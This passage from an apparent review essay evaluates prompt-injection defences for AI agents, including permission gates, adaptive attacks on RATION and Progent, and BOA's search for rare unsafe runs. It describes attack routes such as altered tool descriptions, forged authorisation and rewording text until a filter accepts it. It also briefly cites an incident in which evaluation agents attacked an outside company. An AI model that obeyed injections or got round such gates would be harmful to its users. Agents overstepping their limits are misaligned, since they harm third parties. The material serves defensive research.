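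All seven language models also scored exactly 25% without the gate. The test forced them to choose a tool wherever the software allowed it, so they couldn't refuse when the filter offered only the dangerous one. The matching scores therefore confirm that the gate hides the tool, but they don't show how readily the models would follow an injection.

With the gate, the models used an average of 2,456 tokens per task, only about 17% more than the 2,101 they used with the earlier filter, and they completed every task that required authorisation. But when an injection could forge the authorisation, the gate let through as many attacks as the filter. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that an independent benchmark is the most important test still missing.

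The largest test of the evidence-carrying agents, a replay of 7,488 tasks, is also the weakest evidence because it assumes that every certificate is correct. It therefore checks only that the gate follows its own rules. The 200 complete tasks and 120 browser tasks are more informative because verifiers had to read the actual pages. In another replay, which used real verifiers on 500 items, the gate was never more permissive than with perfect certificates, but it was stricter in 117 decisions. Some of those decisions may have required a user to approve useful actions.

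Zero failures in a test doesn't mean zero risk. If a test has $n$ unsafe cases and none gets through, the method Zhang and colleagues use gives an upper limit of

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

for the true failure rate, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the 1,700 attacks on the verifiers, the limit is 0.22%. They give 2.67% for the complete tasks and 4.3% for the browser tasks, which correspond to about 140 and 85 unsafe cases, because the rest of the tasks were harmless.

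These limits apply to further attacks of the same kinds. The 1,700 attacks fall into 17 categories, and Zhang and colleagues had repaired the verifiers in response to such attacks before running the final count, so the 0.22% limit does not cover attacks outside those categories.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in use. Du and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, as evidence that defences against prompt injection can become much weaker under such attacks. A defence may stop older attack texts only because it was built around them.

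Du and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on RATION, one written by hand and two produced by automated methods that improved the text using feedback from the agent:

| Attack on DTap's telecom tasks | No defence | RATION | RATION with protected tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own attacks | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Written by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| First automated method | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
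| Second automated method | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The handwritten attack was designed with knowledge of the defence, but it was still weak and rarely worked even on an undefended agent. The automated attacks at least roughly doubled RATION's failure rate. Most of their successes came through altered tool descriptions, which RATION's design assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues restored the genuine descriptions before each run, the attack success rate fell to 1.2%. The benchmark's own attacks also stopped working, so they had probably exploited the same weakness.

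With the first automated method, the same attack texts succeeded in 51.2% of runs against Progent and 47.0% against CaMeL. The texts had been tuned to defeat RATION, so these figures don't show how Progent or CaMeL would fare against an attacker who had studied that system.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with their own adaptive attacks, which tried to make the model that writes the rules add permissions for the attacker. Attack success rose only slightly, even though the simulated user approved every expansion of permissions. On the ordinary attacks, a careful reviewer who checked the first policy and each expansion reduced attack success to zero. That reviewer would never approve unrestricted payments, but many busy users would not be as careful.

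It is tempting to conclude that enforced permissions survive adaptive attacks better than learned filters do, but there is little direct evidence. Du and colleagues' adaptive test included no filter of the usual kind, which scans incoming text for injections. On the standard attacks, their results for three such filters were mixed:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | DTap: attack success | DTap: tasks completed |
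|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI Detector | 9.0% | 50.5% | 26.3% | 56.3% |
| DataSentinel | 19.8% | 52.7% | 21.6% | 45.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.1% | 85.4% | 38.1% | 80.0% |
| Progent | 7.1% | 80.9% | 31.1% | 77.1% |

Progent had the lowest attack success rate of the four defenses on AgentDojo. On DTap, two of the filters stopped more attacks than Progent, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with them.

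Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They tested GPT-5.4 as a safety judge in five set-ups, and it admitted between 79% and 99% of unsafe actions. In a separate test, rules modelled on Progent's admitted 23.3%. Their own gate admitted none, but they also chose the cases.

Enforced rules should be harder to get past than filters. An attacker can keep rewording an email until a filter accepts it, but to get past a rule about payees, the attacker has to change something the rule relies on, such as the address book. The known failures of enforced systems fit this pattern, since they involved false tool descriptions, forged authorisation or misleading evidence. A developer can often repair such a weakness once someone has found it, as happened with RATION when its tool descriptions were protected.

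An attacker can also look for a route around the gate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents from a cyber evaluation attacked an outside company. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident is evidence that a gate covers only the paths that pass through it.

### Risk-aware search has not faced an opponent

Researchers have tested C-MCTS, Threshold UCT, CVaR-MCTS, W-MCTS, CATSO and PATSO against random outcomes. They have also tested C-MCTS against errors in its training simulator. None of these tests included an opponent that studied the planner and chose its inputs accordingly.

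A guarantee based on random sampling holds only if future inputs resemble the samples. Suppose 10 of a month's 1,000 invoices are fraudulent. A planner that samples enough of them will correctly estimate a 1% risk that a random invoice is fraudulent. If an attacker then sends 100 more false invoices, 110 out of 1,100 are fraudulent and the risk is 10%. Sampling more of the old invoices would only make the planner more confident in the outdated 1% estimate.

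The attacker can also look for cases that the planner judges badly, and needs only one to succeed. If a risk estimator misses 5% of false invoices and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 50 different versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it, even though the estimator's average error hasn't changed.

W-MCTS comes closest to allowing for this, because it considers distributions of outcomes that differ somewhat from the observed one. However, its allowance is meant for sampling error, so it shrinks as the search continues. Suppose an attacker changes the mix of invoices so that the worst outcome becomes 9 percentage points more likely. With harm measured from 0 to 1, this moves the distribution by 0.09. With the $\varepsilon_0$ of 1.36 that a 95% guarantee needs, the planner allows for a distance of $1.36/\sqrt{100} = 0.136$ after 100 visits, which is enough to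 cover the change. After 10,000 visits it allows for only 0.0136, which is not. A developer could keep the allowance fixed, but the planner would then stay cautious however much it learned.

Game programs assume that the opponent will make its best move. An invoice agent could similarly plan for the worst email it might receive, but nobody can list all possible emails, and the worst one might lead the agent to do anything its tools allow. A hard gate makes this kind of planning more practical. If the agent can pay only accounts in the address book, the planner can ignore false account numbers and consider only which supplier in the address book an email might lead the agent to pay, and how much.

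Rules that ignore probabilities, such as Castellano and colleagues' absolute limit on damage, are also less vulnerable to attack, as long as the model includes the attacker's actions.

TAS doesn't search a tree, but it provides the nearest evidence from language-model agents because it was attacked while using a measure of tail risk. When Pan and colleagues replaced that measure with an average, the success rate of indirect attacks rose from 45.7% to 72.5% on GPT-4o and from 14.0% to 22.3% on Llama3-70B. This suggests that attention to the worst outcomes helps against attacks as well as accidents.

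With the budget removed, TAS should behave much like an undefended agent, but attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the undefended agent. Something else in the set-up must have changed, so removing the budget cannot explain all of the difference between the versions of TAS.

Pan and colleagues also report that TAS still works when 10% of its risk scores are wrong. But an attacker would need only one wrong score, on the payment to ACCT-7781. TAS's language-model scorer reads the call's arguments and the context, and the attacker can influence both.

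Risk-Aware Causal Gating includes a risk penalty in its path search, and its tests included attackers. But the gate hid the dangerous tools at every value of $\lambda$, and Iyer and Babu didn't test the penalty without the gate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a risk term alone would have stopped an attack.

### Searching for rare unsafe runs

Most safety tests run the agent once or a few times on each task. Agents normally choose their words partly at random, so an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently later. If it pays the attacker in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that 20 test runs will include no such payment.

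Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose looking for such runs with a tree search. (They are not the Lin and colleagues who built DreamGuard.) Their method, BOA, uses search to test an agent, not to plan its actions:

1. Starting from a task, BOA generates several possible continuations of the model's output, a few tokens at a time.
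2. A language model judges where each continuation is heading. The search first covers many different openings and then concentrates on branches that look unsafe.
3. When a branch contains a complete tool call, a test environment runs the call and returns the result, and the search continues from there.
4. BOA drops branches that the agent would be too unlikely to produce.
5. It combines the judgements into a safety score between 0 and 1.

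Let $T$ be the set of runs that are likely enough to count. The score is the share of their total probability that belongs to safe runs:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{r \in T,\ r\ \text{safe}} \Pr[r]}{\sum_{r \in T} \Pr[r]}$$

Suppose the invoice agent looks up the payee and pays the supplier with probability 0.60, asks the user with probability 0.25, and pays the attacker with probability 0.05. The remaining 0.10 is spread over runs that are each too unlikely to be counted. The score excludes those runs, so it is $(0.60 + 0.25)/0.90$, or about 0.94.

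The cut-off depends on the length of the run, since every long text is improbable. A run of $n$ tokens counts if its probability is at least $\varepsilon L_n$, where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens in the agent's runs and $\varepsilon$ is a small number the tester chooses. This cut-off can exclude unsafe behaviour that is spread across many different answers. For example, an agent might give one safe answer half the time and otherwise give one of 500 unsafe answers of the same length, each with probability 0.001. Then $L_n$ is about 0.25, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the cut-off is 0.0025. Every unsafe answer falls below it, so the agent scores a perfect 1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would include the unsafe answers but make the search longer.

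Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, although their stated recipe of six tasks from each of eight categories would give only 48. They chose the tasks by running each model once, always taking its most likely next token. The set included tasks that all four models handled safely, tasks that all four handled unsafely, and tasks with mixed results. The best average scores were 0.53 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.88 even on the tasks that every model had handled safely in the single run, so the search found unsafe runs that the single run had missed.

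The paper claims that BOA also finds runs that repeated sampling misses, but its experiments compare BOA only with a single run. Lin and colleagues say that for most of the models a search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. Searches took between two and six minutes per task on average, with a limit of ten minutes. A fair comparison would give BOA and repeated sampling the same amount of computation. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the benefit comes from the search and how much from trying more than once.

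The scores are also harder to interpret than the formula suggests. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge calls safe. BOA deliberately explores branches that look unsafe, so an unweighted fraction would make the agent seem more dangerous than it is. A score of 0.53 may not mean a 47% chance of unsafe behaviour. BOA also treats tool calls with errors as safe because they can't run, which raises weak models' scores.

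On seven prompt-injection tasks, Lin and colleagues also measured a defence and a stronger attack. The defence was a prompt warning the model about injected instructions, and the stronger attack was a less conspicuous version of the original:

| Model | Original attack | With the warning | Less conspicuous attack, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.086 |
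| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.679 |

The warning helped every model, and the less conspicuous attack lowered every score. Lin and colleagues don't report how well the warning worked against that attack, so Qwen2.5-32B's perfect score applies only to seven tasks and one version of the attack.

The BOA experiments didn't include an agent with a permission gate, but BOA could be adapted to test one. The test environment would refuse forbidden calls, as it already does with faulty ones, and the search would then concentrate on harmful calls that the policy allows, such as paying an invoice twice. BOA would still keep the attacker's email fixed while it varied the agent's response, so finding the most damaging email would require a second search over what the attacker might write.
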